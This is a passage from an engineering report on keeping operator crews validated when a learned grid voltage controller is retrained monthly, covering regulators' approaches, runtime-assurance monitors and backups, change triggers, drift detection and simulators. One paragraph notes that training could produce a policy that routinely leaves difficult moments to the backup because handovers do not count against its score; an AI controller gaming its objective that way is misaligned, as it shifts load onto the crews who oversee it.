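Aviation regulators have been more cautious about software that changes in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, distinguishes learned AI, which is trained before it enters service and then stays fixed, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. Engineers can assess a learned system before anyone uses it, but a learning system would need assurance throughout its operation, and the roadmap does not provide a method for approving one.

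Under this distinction, a controller retrained every month is a series of learned systems. Grid Mind would be a learning system if used as its developers intended.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a similar distinction in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers models trained offline and frozen before approval but excludes learning in service. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

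The FDA would consider a plan under which a device updates itself within boundaries, while the FAA and EASA have concentrated on fixed models. The aviation approach helps human-factors validation because it gives a crew a definite version to learn. But a company that retrains monthly would need new assurance 12 times a year, a burden that change plans are meant to remove.

### How fixed limits work

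Runtime assurance is meant to make the choice of policy matter less. Engineers leave the complicated controller in charge most of the time but add a monitor, a simple backup controller and a rule for switching between the two controllers. Lui Sha described this design, known as the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, covers the same idea for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully.

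For the voltage controller, the sequence at each decision would be as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates the worst that could happen before the next decision, 30 seconds later, if that action went ahead.
3. If the backup controller could still keep voltage above 0.95 from there, the proposed action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes over and the operators get an alarm.

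Engineers call the conditions from which the backup can always keep the grid within its limits the recoverable set, $R$. Let $F(s_t, a)$ be all the states that could follow from state $s_t$ and action $a$ in the next 30 seconds. The action that reaches the grid is then

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(s_t) & \text{if } F(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \subseteq R, \\ b(s_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is the learned policy and $b$ is the backup. If the grid starts inside $R$, it stays there. Either the learned action keeps it inside or the backup does. The reasoning never uses any property of $\pi$, so it holds for every version that the company will ever train.

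Suppose, for illustration, that voltage can fall by at most 0.004 in 30 seconds and that the backup, which switches in capacitor banks, needs up to a minute to stop a fall. Voltage could drop by 0.008 in that minute, so the backup has to start at 0.958 or higher to keep voltage from going below 0.95. Before the backup starts, the learned controller might make one more decision that doesn't help, and voltage could fall by another 0.004. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup whenever voltage is below 0.962.

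The guarantee depends on these assumptions. If voltage can fall faster than 0.004 in 30 seconds, or a faulty sensor reads 0.98 when the true value is 0.95, the backup will start too late. More cautious assumptions would raise the switching point, but the backup would then interrupt the learned controller more often when nothing was wrong. The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16 faced the same trade-off. The system takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground, but it waits until the last moment because the designers did not want it to interfere with normal flying.

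### Does validating the limits cover every policy?

Fixed limits might solve the retraining problem. The monitor, the backup and the switching rule never change, so they can be treated as constants that a simulator has to reproduce, like conventional plant controls. The company validates its crews once on the limits and on the handover that follows when the backup takes over. It can then retrain the policy as often as it wants, because no policy can take the grid outside the range the crews were tested for. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US similarly advise constraining an AI's outputs.

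The earlier example supports this argument. The crew failed to notice that the controller had stopped responding because they expected it to act at 0.96, while the new version acted at 0.98. With fixed limits, the backup would take over at 0.962 and sound an alarm, whatever the crew expected. If the backup also failed, a crew that responded to the alarm would have six minutes before voltage reached 0.95, with any version of the policy. That is less than the 15 minutes a crew familiar with version 2 would have had, but the crew would no longer need to know which version was running.

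But the argument also assumes that the crew's role begins at the handover and that handovers are much alike, and retraining can undermine both assumptions.

#### More handovers, or fewer

Suppose the validated version acts when voltage falls to 0.98 and stops nearly every dip early, so the backup takes over only once a month. The engineers then retrain with more weight on reducing switch wear, and the new version waits until 0.96. The backup takes over at 0.962, so the new version will hardly ever act on a slow dip. If voltage would dip below 0.96 once every 12-hour shift, as in the nuclear plant example, the crews now have about 60 handovers a month.

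Each of the eight crews used to have one handover every eight months and now has seven or eight a month. If a crew needs ten minutes to find out what happened and return control to the learned policy, the chance that an unrelated fault starts during one of these ten-minute periods rises from about 0.02 percent to 1.4 percent. The limits have kept voltage safe every time, but the crews were validated for an occasional handover. They now have one on almost every shift, sometimes while dealing with something else, and they may start to dismiss the alarm.

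Engineers could catch this version by testing it offline with the limits in place and counting the handovers. They would also need to include those handovers in the reward. Otherwise, training could produce a policy that routinely leaves difficult moments to the backup, because the backup's switching would not count against the policy's score.

An update can also make handovers too rare for crews to stay in practice. If a better version reduced them to one a year, each crew would have one every eight years on average.

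#### The same voltage, a harder handover

Two versions can reach the switching point at the same voltage and leave the grid in very different conditions. One might arrive at 0.962 with half its capacitors unused and its batteries charged. Another, trained to avoid small dips above all else, might have already used all of them. A monitor that checks only voltage would treat the two alike, but in the second case the backup has nothing left to switch in.

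Engineers can correct this by including the reserves in the recoverable set, so that the backup takes over before they run out. This restores the physical guarantee. But a crew that takes over with only the minimum reserve has fewer options than one with plenty, and a validation in which the reserves were always ample would provide little evidence of how that crew would manage.

#### Strange behaviour inside the limits

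A new version might move voltage from 0.97 to 1.03 and back every few minutes, perhaps because this slightly reduces line losses. The voltage would never reach the limits, but a crew watching it could reasonably conclude that the controller was failing and switch to manual control. That handover would be unnecessary, and the monitor would not have prompted it.

The company could forbid crews to step in before the monitor does, so that their part begins at the handover, as the argument requires. But then crews could not stop a controller that was doing something harmful the engineers had not foreseen, such as responding to a faulty sensor. As long as crews may intervene when they see fit, the policy's behavior inside the limits affects what they do.

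Some forms of runtime assurance avoid visible handovers by adjusting each unsafe action just enough to make it safe. This avoids interrupting the operators, but it can hide a deteriorating policy. Until the correcting software failed, the operators might not be able to tell a version that needed 500 corrections a day from one that needed none.

### Further limits and their cost

Engineers could add limits designed for the operators as well as the grid. Each limit would bring the retrained controller closer to the one the crews were tested with, but would also reduce the benefit of retraining. The calculations below assume that voltage follows the controller's target exactly and that the added limits don't apply to the backup.

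Limiting how fast the controller may change the target would make it easier to follow. With a limit of 0.005 per decision, the swings between 0.97 and 1.03 would take at least six minutes in each direction, which gives the crew time to see what is happening. Stopping the swings would require another limit, on how often the controller may reverse direction. The rate limit would also slow the response to a real voltage drop. Correcting a dip of 0.03 would take six decisions instead of one, or three minutes in total. If voltage were also falling by 0.004 per decision, the controller would gain only 0.001 each time and need 15 minutes, so the backup would probably have to step in more often.

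A limit on handovers would deal with the crew's workload directly. The company could allow four in any 30 days and return to the validated version at the fifth. The version that caused two a day would reach the fifth on its third day, and the company would go without that version's savings for the rest of the month. If the validated version averages one handover a month and they occur independently, it would cause a false alarm, with five or more in a month, only about once in 23 years. Storms cause several dips at once, so false alarms would be more frequent than that. The crews would also need clear notice of the return to the old version, since that is also a change of controller.

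Limiting the learned policy's authority is probably the most effective fix. A fixed, conventional controller would calculate a voltage target, and the learned policy could move it by no more than 0.02 either way. No two versions of the policy could then differ by more than 0.04 in the same situation. The policy also couldn't leave the target unchanged during a serious dip. If the conventional rule raised the target by 0.03, every version would raise it by at least 0.01. Crews could learn the conventional rule once and use it to judge any version.

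How much this costs depends on how far the best target is from the conventional one. Suppose they are 0.05 apart, and the extra line losses grow with the square of the distance from the best target. Moving 0.02 towards it would leave a gap of 0.03 and capture

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.03}{0.05}\right)^2 = 64 \text{ percent}$$

of the possible saving. With an authority of 0.01, the saving would fall to 36 percent. With none, the crews' validation would be as durable as for any conventional controller, but the company would have no reason to retrain.

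The company would also have to keep the limit fixed. If retrained versions kept reaching 0.02, its engineers would have a good economic case for raising the limit to 0.04, much as Boeing had an engineering reason to expand MCAS's authority. Crews validated with the narrower limit would then supervise a controller that could depart twice as far from the rule they had learned.

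## What should trigger a new validation?

A company with an approved change plan and fixed limits still has to decide when its crews need another test. It could test them when the controller changes, when measured performance changes, or when a set time has passed. Comparing two versions of the controller gives the earliest warning, because engineers can do it before installing the new one. Monitoring performance can reveal problems that the comparison missed, but it often takes years. Testing on a fixed date requires no measurements, but the date may fall long before or long after a test is needed.

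### Measuring a change in the controller

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, lists changes after which earlier safety evidence may no longer hold, even if nothing has visibly failed. They include replacing or fine-tuning a model, recalibrating a sensor and giving the system new users. Every monthly update to a voltage controller would be on such a list, so the company also needs to measure how much each update affects its crews. Five measurements would catch most of the changes that can surprise them:

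- what equipment the controller can operate, and how far it can move each setting
- which alarms and displays the crew sees, how often each alarm sounds and what it means
- how early the controller acts, which determines how much warning the crew gets if it fails
- how often control passes to the crew
- in what share of safety-critical scenarios the new version acts differently from the validated one

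Engineers can read the controller's authority from its settings. To check most other properties, they have to run the old and new versions through the same scenarios, with any fixed limits in place, and compare the results. Cases where the two versions make different decisions can also reveal a change that nobody thought to look for, such as the new version regularly using a distant generator.

The comparison takes little effort because it needs no crew. If engineers found no difference in 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios, they could be 95 percent confident that the versions differ in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios. At ten seconds of computing per scenario, the run would take a little over eight hours.

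*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. The permanent set makes results comparable from month to month, and the fresh set covers conditions that have only recently appeared. *RADE* counts how often two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering a request or passing it to a person, and notes that this count misses changes within a type. Similarly, engineers who recorded only whether the voltage controller acted would miss a version that raised the voltage by 0.03 instead of 0.01.

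According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update may need only a local check if it preserves the component's interface contract, the properties that other parts of the system rely on. If the boundary between components changes, several safety claims may fail at once. Crews also rely on the controller, so the company could list what crews may assume about it, such as that it always acts before voltage falls to 0.976. A version that met every assumption would need much less testing than one that broke any of them.

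### Small updates that add up

Suppose that each of twelve monthly updates changes the controller's action in 0.5 percent of safety-critical situations. Let $v_0$ be the validated version, $v_{12}$ the version after a year, and $D$ the decision disagreement between two versions. Then

$$D(v_0, v_{12}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{12} D(v_{i-1}, v_i) = 12 \times 0.5\% = 6\%.$$

The inequality holds because $v_0$ and $v_{12}$ can differ only in situations that at least one update changed. The total reaches 6 percent if every update changes different situations. If the updates change situations at random and never restore the original action, a few overlap and the total is about 5.8 percent. If later updates undo earlier ones, the total could be close to zero.

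A company that compared each version only with the previous one would record 0.5 percent every month in all these cases. With a 1 percent trigger, it would never test its crews again. The statistic in *RADE* also compares consecutive versions, so a company using it would need to separately compare each new version with the one its crews validated.

US medical device makers already have to track cumulative change. According to the National Law Review, they compare a changed device with the "original device", usually the one the FDA most recently cleared. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) described an earlier draft that called for making this comparison at every change and assessing all changes since the last clearance. According to DiMe, a digital medicine society, the manufacturer must submit a new application if the combined effect crosses the FDA's threshold.

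The NRC's review manual describes a related problem in control rooms that owners modernise through many small changes. Staff may become unsure exactly how each new interface works, and owners may not train them properly on changes that seem minor.

The previous version also matters because the crews know it best. Suppose they passed their validation with a controller that acts at 0.98, worked for a year with versions that acted at 0.96, and then received one that acts at 0.98 again. A comparison with the validated version would show no change, but crews used to seeing no action at 0.97 might not notice if the new version failed to act there. The company therefore needs to compare each new version with the validated one to decide whether the validation still holds, and with the previous one to decide what to tell the crews.

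### Monitoring the crews

Nuclear plants rely on monitoring rather than repeated validations. Human performance monitoring, the last of the twelve elements in the NRC's manual, starts when the owner first loads fuel and continues for the life of the plant. It is meant to ensure that the ISV's conclusions remain valid and that later changes do not significantly degrade safety. The NRC "does not intend" owners to repeat the full validation periodically, but it wants enough evidence that staff have kept the skills their training requires. The NRC restated the purpose of monitoring in March 2026, in guidance on tailoring human-factors reviews to new reactors.

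The owner should track trends in performance, watching the actions most important to safety most closely, and catch any decline before it compromises safety. Real accidents are rare, so the manual suggests monitoring performance in the simulator during regular training. When a significant failure occurs, the owner should find out why it happened and whether the same cause could affect other parts of the plant. After a modification, the owner should also look for negative transfer of training, in which habits that suited the old equipment interfere with using the new.

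This approach suits a plant whose design stays fixed between documented changes. Crews practise with the same automation year after year, so last year's training results are good evidence about next year. If the automation changes monthly, January's results may be for a controller that crews no longer use in June.

Engineers' methods for keeping safety evidence current start from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the field, describes work in which monitoring can prompt engineers to update this evidence and evaluate safety again. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Herd, Heinemann and colleagues attach safety performance indicators to the claims, each of which compares a measurement with a threshold.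 Their example is software that detects traffic cones at simulated road works, but an indicator could also count how often people have to intervene.

After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, they calculate belief in a claim, disbelief and uncertainty as

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

For crews that take over from a controller, ten successes and no failures give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With 382 successes and eight failures, belief is 0.97 and uncertainty is 0.005. The first case has a higher success rate but much less evidence.

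Herd and colleagues also lower confidence immediately when an indicator crosses its threshold, instead of averaging the violation into a long good record. They acknowledge that this departs from Bayes' rule, so the result is not an ordinary probability. It is still sensible for crews, because the company should investigate a failed takeover immediately rather than wait for a trend. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that monitoring systems typically show only whether a system has violated a limit, not how likely it is to fail.

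### How long a decline takes to show

Suppose crews fail in 2 percent of the interventions in which they take over from the controller, and a new version raises this to 4 percent. The number of interventions needed to detect the increase is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} + 0.842\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96}}{0.04 - 0.02}\right)^2 \approx 390.$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real doubling. In 390 interventions, the company would expect about eight failures at the old rate and 16 at the doubled rate, and it would raise the alarm at 13 failures.

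If the crews together intervene twice a week, 390 interventions take three years and nine months. In that time the company would install about 45 versions, with eight or nine interventions each. The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays at 4 percent after the increase. In practice, the company could not tell which version had caused the problem, or whether a later one had already fixed it.

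Large declines show up sooner. If the failure rate jumped to 20 percent, an alarm set to trigger at the second failure within 14 interventions would detect the change 80 percent of the time, with a 3 percent chance of a false alarm. Timing each takeover would also help. If takeover times have a standard deviation of two minutes, engineers could detect an average increase of one minute after about 25 interventions, or three months. But if the crew never notices that the controller has failed, there is no takeover to time, so engineers would also have to search the operating records for failures the crew missed.

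A long record without accidents doesn't solve the problem either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that such a record may reflect limited use, conservative operators, incomplete reporting or chance. It recommends watching for earlier signs of trouble, such as people or the software that enforces the limits intervening more often.

### Detecting drift in the data

Drift detection checks for changes in the conditions a controller faces by comparing recent operating data with reference data, often the training data of the version in use (*Update Opacity*, 2026). A marked difference can lead a company to investigate, retrain or return to an earlier version. For a controller that uses reinforcement learning, engineers can also compare the sequences of states it passes through, as in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025).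 If voltage used to recover from 0.97 in two steps and now takes five, the method could detect this.

The usual reference data is a poor guide to whether a validation still holds, because each retraining replaces it with newer data. A company that retrained monthly would always be comparing the present with the recent past, so a grid that changed slowly over several years might never set off the alarm. The company should therefore also keep a set of reference data from the time of the validation.

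Slow drift also takes longer to detect and recover from than sudden drift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) reports that detection and recovery each took about a quarter longer in an image-recognition test.

How often a model is retrained depends heavily on the choice of drift detector. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), one detector found no drift in an Alibaba dataset, so the model performed the same as one that was never retrained. In a Google dataset, two other detectors signalled drift so often that retraining in response used more energy than retraining on a schedule.

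*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) combines three detectors and raises an alarm only if all three agree. Its designers could tolerate a short delay but wanted few false alarms. A control room might prefer to act when any one detector raises an alarm. Suppose each detector independently catches 80 percent of real changes and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet months. All three would agree on only 51 percent of real changes, while at least one would catch 99 percent. The control room would then get false alarms in 14 percent of quiet months, which is acceptable if engineers only have to repeat an overnight comparison. They would need to involve the crews only if that comparison, using scenarios that reflect the new conditions, found a difference that mattered.

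### Testing by the calendar

A fixed schedule is easy to enforce because nobody has to agree on what counts as a change. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that updating risk models purely by the calendar can be too slow when conditions change quickly and wasteful when they don't. Crew tests have the same problem. With annual tests and monthly retraining, the version in use would on average be about six updates ahead of the one the crews had tested.

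Elapsed time should also be a trigger because the other triggers can miss changes. Crews that rarely take over get out of practice, and experienced operators retire. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that a claim about an AI system can become stale even if the system never fails a release test. A full validation every two years would be a reasonable backstop, even if nothing else had triggered one. That is stricter than nuclear practice, but a nuclear design does not normally change every month.

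### When there are no versions to compare

A controller that learned in service and adjusted its policy after every decision, once every 30 seconds, would go through 2,880 policies a day. Engineers could copy one and test it overnight, but the controller would have replaced it within 30 seconds of the copy being made. Crew performance would also be hard to interpret, because each intervention would involve a slightly different policy.

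Periodic snapshots are a partial remedy. The company could save a copy of the policy every night, compare it with the validated version, and restore the last copy that passed if the difference was too large. The controller could still change for the worse between snapshots, so the faster it learns, the more often the company would have to take them.

Bounded adaptation restricts the learning itself. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a control method that makes updates depend on stability conditions and accumulated error, but finds that real-time checks of updated models remain scarce. Stability conditions protect the equipment, but the crews would need separate bounds, such as a rule that learning may move the voltage at which the controller acts only between 0.976 and 0.98. Even narrow bounds may not make a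 controller easy to supervise. The X-15's adaptive controller changed only one gain for each direction of motion, and it could still mask faults from pilots.

The NRC has studied a simpler version of this problem in adaptive automation, which shifts work between operators and automation in real time, for example when operators are overloaded. *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, by Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, found the NRC's guidance sufficient for reviewing how operators monitor such systems and detect failures, but not for reviewing what should trigger a shift or how long each arrangement should last. If designers define the arrangements beforehand, crews can at least practise each one, but they can't practise with policies that later retraining has yet to produce.

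A company could also prevent the controller from learning in service and install new policies only as separate, tested versions. This seems the best choice for now if crews must be ready to take over within minutes. Performance need not suffer much, since the engineers in Jiangsu released a new model twice a week. Continuous learning would do much better only if the grid changed a great deal within a few days.

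### Three levels of testing

The scheme below is this report's synthesis, not a regulator's rule, and its thresholds are illustrative. Like the NRC's grading in NUREG-1764, it scales the effort to the risk. It also follows *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, which suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when a system's core behaviour or physical authority changes.

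| Condition | No crew test | Targeted test | Full validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and functions | Unchanged | Reduced | Expanded |
| Alarms and displays | Unchanged | One changes in form, meaning or frequency | Several change |
| Crew's warning if the controller fails | At most one minute shorter | More than one minute shorter, but still at least 12 minutes | Less than 12 minutes |
| Number of handovers | Between half and twice as many | Less than half, or two to five times as many | More than five times as many |
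| Safety-critical scenarios with another visible difference | Under 1 percent | 1 to 10 percent | Over 10 percent |
| Crew performance in service | No failure traced to the controller's behaviour | One such failure | Repeated failures |
| Time | Less than a year since any crew test | A year since any crew test | Two years since the last full validation |

The company compares each new version with the validated one, and the most serious result determines the level of testing. If no crew test is needed, the company still tells the crews what has changed. In a targeted test, crews run only the scenarios that the change could affect. To decide which scenarios to leave out, the company could use three questions that the NRC gives its reviewers for a similar purpose: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A full validation repeats the whole range of scenarios.

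The 12-minute minimum is nine minutes plus a margin of one third, where nine minutes is the assumed time that the slowest crew in the validation took to notice a failed controller and take over. The limit of 1 percent of scenarios comes from the earlier bound on crew failures, under which such differences add at most one percentage point to the failure rate.

A visible difference is one an operator could notice, such as different equipment being used or a voltage setting that differs by at least 0.01. If engineers counted every tiny difference, almost every new version would need a full validation. But the 1 percent limit works only if the differences they ignore are harmless.

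The company should also decide in advance who can declare that a version has crossed a threshold, and how soon a test must follow. The new version should stay out of service until the crews pass that test.

### The voltage controller under the scheme

Suppose the validated version of the controller acts at 0.98 of nominal voltage, which gives the crew 15 minutes' warning if the controller fails during the slow voltage drop of the earlier examples. Each monthly retraining then lowers this threshold by 0.001, which shortens the warning by half a minute.

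The first two updates need no crew test. The third leaves 13.5 minutes of warning, so the crews take a targeted test in which the controller fails during a slow voltage drop. If they pass, that becomes the new baseline for warning time, but the baselines for everything the test did not cover do not change. The sixth update leaves 12 minutes and requires another targeted test. The seventh leaves 11.5, which is below the minimum, so the company has to run a full validation.

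A security patch that left the policy and displays unchanged would need no crew test. A version that acted slightly earlier, at 0.985, would not need one either if nothing else changed, because crews that still expected action at 0.98 would have the same 15 minutes as in their validation. The version trained to spare the switches would need a full validation because it waits until 0.96 and because it raises handovers from one a month to about 60.

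### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

The one-minute limit on lost warning time is a judgement, since losing 61 seconds affects a crew about as much as losing 59. The threshold of a fivefold increase in handovers is also a judgement, but the 12-minute minimum is based on how crews performed. The criteria for an ISV also rest partly on judgement, and the applicant sets them before the test. A company should likewise set its thresholds before it knows which version they will affect. Otherwise its engineers would decide case by case, often when a new version was ready and a test would delay it.

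Research offers limited help with setting numerical thresholds. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) mentions a method that automatically tunes the threshold for unacceptable drift, but the method optimises the software's performance. Tuning a threshold for crew performance would require data linking controller changes to operators' mistakes. Medical regulators face a similar gap. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked what triggers a more intensive evaluation of AI devices already in use.

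Targeted tests would gradually supply some of that data. If crews handled losses of two or three minutes without difficulty in several tests, the company could justify raising the one-minute limit, but it should lower the limit if they struggled. Engineers might be tempted to keep each update just under a threshold. Because the baseline stays fixed, two updates that each took 59 seconds from the crews would together exceed the one-minute limit.

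### Would costly tests discourage safety fixes?

Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a manufacturer that changes its software to significantly improve safety, for example by reducing a known risk, will probably need a new clearance. The extra work discourages manufacturers from making such improvements. A grid company could be discouraged in the same way if every important fix led to months of crew testing.

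The FDA allows some changes without a new application. A manufacturer that changes its software solely to strengthen cybersecurity only has to document its reasons, according to the National Law Review. Manufacturers using the FDA's flowchart also check whether a change only returns the device to its most recently cleared specification, according to MPO's *Regulatory Perspectives*. A grid company could similarly return to its validated policy without a new validation, but it would have to warn crews used to a later version.

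For other fixes, the company has to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of confusing its crews. Suppose a flaw gives the controller a 1 percent chance of failing each month, and crews miss 2 percent of failures. The monthly chance of a missed failure is $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$. A fix reduces the chance of failure to 0.1 percent but changes the controller's behaviour, so crews now miss 10 percent of failures. The monthly chance of a missed failure falls to $0.001 \times 0.10 = 0.0001$, so waiting three months for a full validation would be more dangerous than installing the fix at once.

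If crews missed more than 20 percent of failures after the fix, the balance would reverse. A test in which all eight crews succeeded could not rule that out, because the upper bound on the miss rate would still be 31 percent. The company would therefore have to rely partly on judgement whether or not it ran a test.

An emergency procedure could let the company install such a fix immediately if it documented both risks and briefed every crew before its next shift. The company would then run a targeted test within 30 days and any full validation required by a fixed date, much as the NRC sometimes accepts a preliminary ISV. The update should contain only the fix, so that the company cannot use the procedure to avoid testing unrelated changes.

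Costly tests might also lead a company to save up its routine retraining changes for one large release a year. According to the NRC's manual, making all control-room modifications at once spares staff from training on temporary arrangements but can greatly change how they operate the plant. For a retrained controller, one well-prepared change a year may be easier on the crews than twelve small ones, though the controller would rely on older data. The company could still retrain more often if it trained each new version to stay close to the validated one, as long as that did not reduce performance too much.

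## How would simulators and crews keep up?

A crew test is of little use unless the simulator's controller behaves like the one in service. Nuclear plants have detailed rules for keeping simulators and crews up to date, but those rules are designed for plants that change slowly. The industry's simulator standard gives an owner up to two years to copy a plant change into the simulator. A controller retrained every month would go through 24 versions in that time, and 12 between operators' annual simulator tests.

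### How closely a nuclear simulator must match its plant

US nuclear operators train and take their licence examinations on a simulator, a copy of their control room connected to a computer model of their plant. 10 CFR 55.46, *Simulation facilities* (eCFR), requires the simulator to respond as the plant would to operators' actions and to normal conditions, disturbances and accidents. The owner must test the simulator throughout its life, correct any discrepancies found, and show the NRC any failed tests not yet resolved. The regulation sets no deadline for updating the simulator after the plant changes.

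The deadlines come from an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5. Under the 2009 edition, as explained in the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues Clarification on ANSI/ANS-3.5-2009* (2010), the owner has 12 months to identify a plant modification that affects the simulator and another 12 to add it to the simulator. For the first round of changes after a plant or simulator starts operating, the limit is 30 months. The society calls these periods ample and notes that complex modifications can take a long time. In April 2026 the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) proposed endorsing the standard's 2018 edition.

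NRC staff expect more of a simulator used for licensing. In answers to industry questions after meetings in 2003 and 2004, they wrote that such a simulator should almost always match the plant as built. If a recent modification has made the two differ, the owner needs approval to use the simulator for an examination and must train operators on the differences. The staff wanted to prevent negative training, in which operators learn habits that are wrong in the real plant.

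Suppose the owner of the nuclear plant in the earlier example took the full 24 months to copy version 2 of its voltage controller into its simulator. By then the plant would be running version 26. The simulator would also break one of the standard's performance criteria, quoted by the NRC staff, which requires it to produce exactly the alarms and automatic actions that the plant would produce in the same circumstances. If the simulator's controller acts at 0.98 of nominal voltage and the plant's now waits until 0.96, the simulator takes an action that the plant would not.

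Nuclear plants already update their simulators on a regular schedule to match one part of the plant, the reactor's fuel. New fuel changes how the reactor responds to its controls. If trainees use a simulator to get the reactor-control experience required for a licence, its model must replicate the most recent fuel load. Part 53 has a similar rule. ANSI/ANS-3.5 also requires the owner to test the simulated core in each fuel cycle against the acceptance criteria in the plant's procedures.

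A company could treat a retrained policy the same way, loading each new version into the simulator and running a fixed set of acceptance tests. But a fuel cycle typically lasts 18 to 24 months, and engineers know the design of the next core well in advance, whereas a new policy does not exist until its training ends.

### Running the real controller in the simulator

The company can connect the controller's actual software, with the same learned numbers, to the simulated grid. The simulator reproduces everything the controller does, including behavior nobody has noticed yet, and installing a new version may require only copying a file. Engineers used the same approach with the X-15's adaptive controller.

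The main difficulty is keeping the real software in step with the simulation. Instructors freeze a simulation to discuss what has happened, rewind it, or restart it from a saved state, but the real software may have its own clock and memory. The nuclear standard calls a device or program that runs alongside the simulation a stimulated component. The American Nuclear Society received a question about digital chart recorders, which many plants had installed in their simulators and which could not rewind. After a rewind, a trainee might see different histories on the recorder and the plant computer. Owners may keep such a device if they document the noticeable differences and assess their effect on training.

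A controller with the same limitation would cause more trouble, because it acts on what it remembers. Suppose the voltage controller averages its last ten readings, taken 30 seconds apart, and raises the voltage if the average is 0.98 or lower. The instructor lets voltage sit at 0.95 for five minutes, then rewinds to a time when it was steady at 0.99. After $k$ new readings, the average is

$$\frac{0.99k + 0.95(10-k)}{10} = 0.95 + 0.004k.$$

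The average does not rise above 0.98 until the eighth new reading. For the first seven decisions, or three and a half minutes, the controller would respond to a voltage drop that hasn't happened yet in the rewound exercise. Engineers can prevent this by saving the controller's memory along with the state of the grid, if the supplier gives them access to that memory.

A supplier might not provide a second copy of the software. If the policy runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could also replace it between one crew's test and the next. A company that plans to test its crews should therefore settle both points in the purchase contract.

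The copy also needs the same inputs as the original. Real readings contain noise, gaps and delays, so the copy may act differently if the simulator supplies perfect readings. To check the copy, engineers can replay a day of recorded readings and compare its actions with those of the live controller. The two sets of actions should match exactly unless the policy acts partly at random. NRC staff recommend a similar check when an owner moves a simulator to new computers, since the same tests should give similar results before and after the move.

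### Imitating its behaviour

A company without access to the real software could build an imitation. An engineer might write a simple rule that raises the voltage at 0.98, or train a model on records of the controller's past actions. The imitation can freeze and rewind with the rest of the simulator.

The imitation's accuracy matters most in emergencies, which make up most of the crew tests, but it would be hardest to establish there because operating records describe mainly ordinary days. Even an imitation that got only 1 percent of decisions wrong would depart from the real controller at least once in about 70 percent of one-hour scenarios, by the earlier calculation for two versions, if its errors were independent.

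Those errors could also hide the effect of an update. If retraining changes 0.5 percent of the controller's decisions and the imitation gets 1 percent of them wrong, crews would see about twice as many false differences as real ones. A model trained on operating records would also always lag behind the controller, since a new version has no records until it has been in service for a while.

According to the NRC staff, the standard's 1998 edition requires owners to revalidate a simulator whenever a model change could affect how faithfully it represents the plant. If the controller were retrained monthly, owners would have to validate 12 imitations of it a year. An imitation therefore makes sense mainly for a controller that rarely changes, or for a first lesson on how the controller works. The real software is much better for testing crews.

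### A copy of a controller that keeps learning

If a controller learns in service, even a simulator copy that engineers refresh every night will be 2,880 adjustments behind by the following night. Many of those adjustments may be tiny, but nobody can tell without comparing the copy with the controller.

Testing eight crews for two days each on one simulator takes 16 working days. If engineers updated the simulator's copy of the controller every night, no two crews would be tested on the same version. If they kept one copy throughout, it would be about three weeks old by the last crew's test.

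Engineers should switch off the copy's learning in the simulator and restore the saved policy before every run. Otherwise, the copy would adapt to failures and emergencies as if they were common, because crews spend much of their simulator time on them. It would also learn from each crew's mistakes before the next crew arrived. But with learning switched off, crews would practise with a fixed controller, whereas the real one might change its behaviour in response to their manual interventions.

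### Conditions that the simulator cannot produce

A simulator can run an exact copy of the retrained controller and still not show crews what retraining has changed. A company retrains the controller because conditions on the grid have changed, and the simulator's grid model may not include the new conditions.

Suppose many solar parks have connected to the grid and the retrained controller has learned to act early when clouds cut their output, but the simulator still treats solar output as steady. The old and new versions of the controller then behave identically in every exercise, and the crews pass without seeing the difference.

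Engineers can avoid this by first comparing the two versions on recorded readings from the real grid. If the versions differ in 200 of 10,000 recorded situations, the engineers should recreate those 200 in the simulator. If the versions differ in only 150 of the recreated situations, the engineers can check the other 50 for what the simulator lacks.

Real disturbances can also be used to check the simulator. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training* (2022), an early draft of the guide proposed in 2026, encourages owners to test within 120 days of a plant event whether the simulator reproduces it. A grid company could do the same, but it would have to keep every version of the policy, because it would install about four new ones in those 120 days and the latest might have handled the event differently.

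If such a test shows that the simulator has been seriously wrong, NRC staff expect the owner, besides repairing the model, to find out what operators wrongly learned from it and retrain them where necessary.

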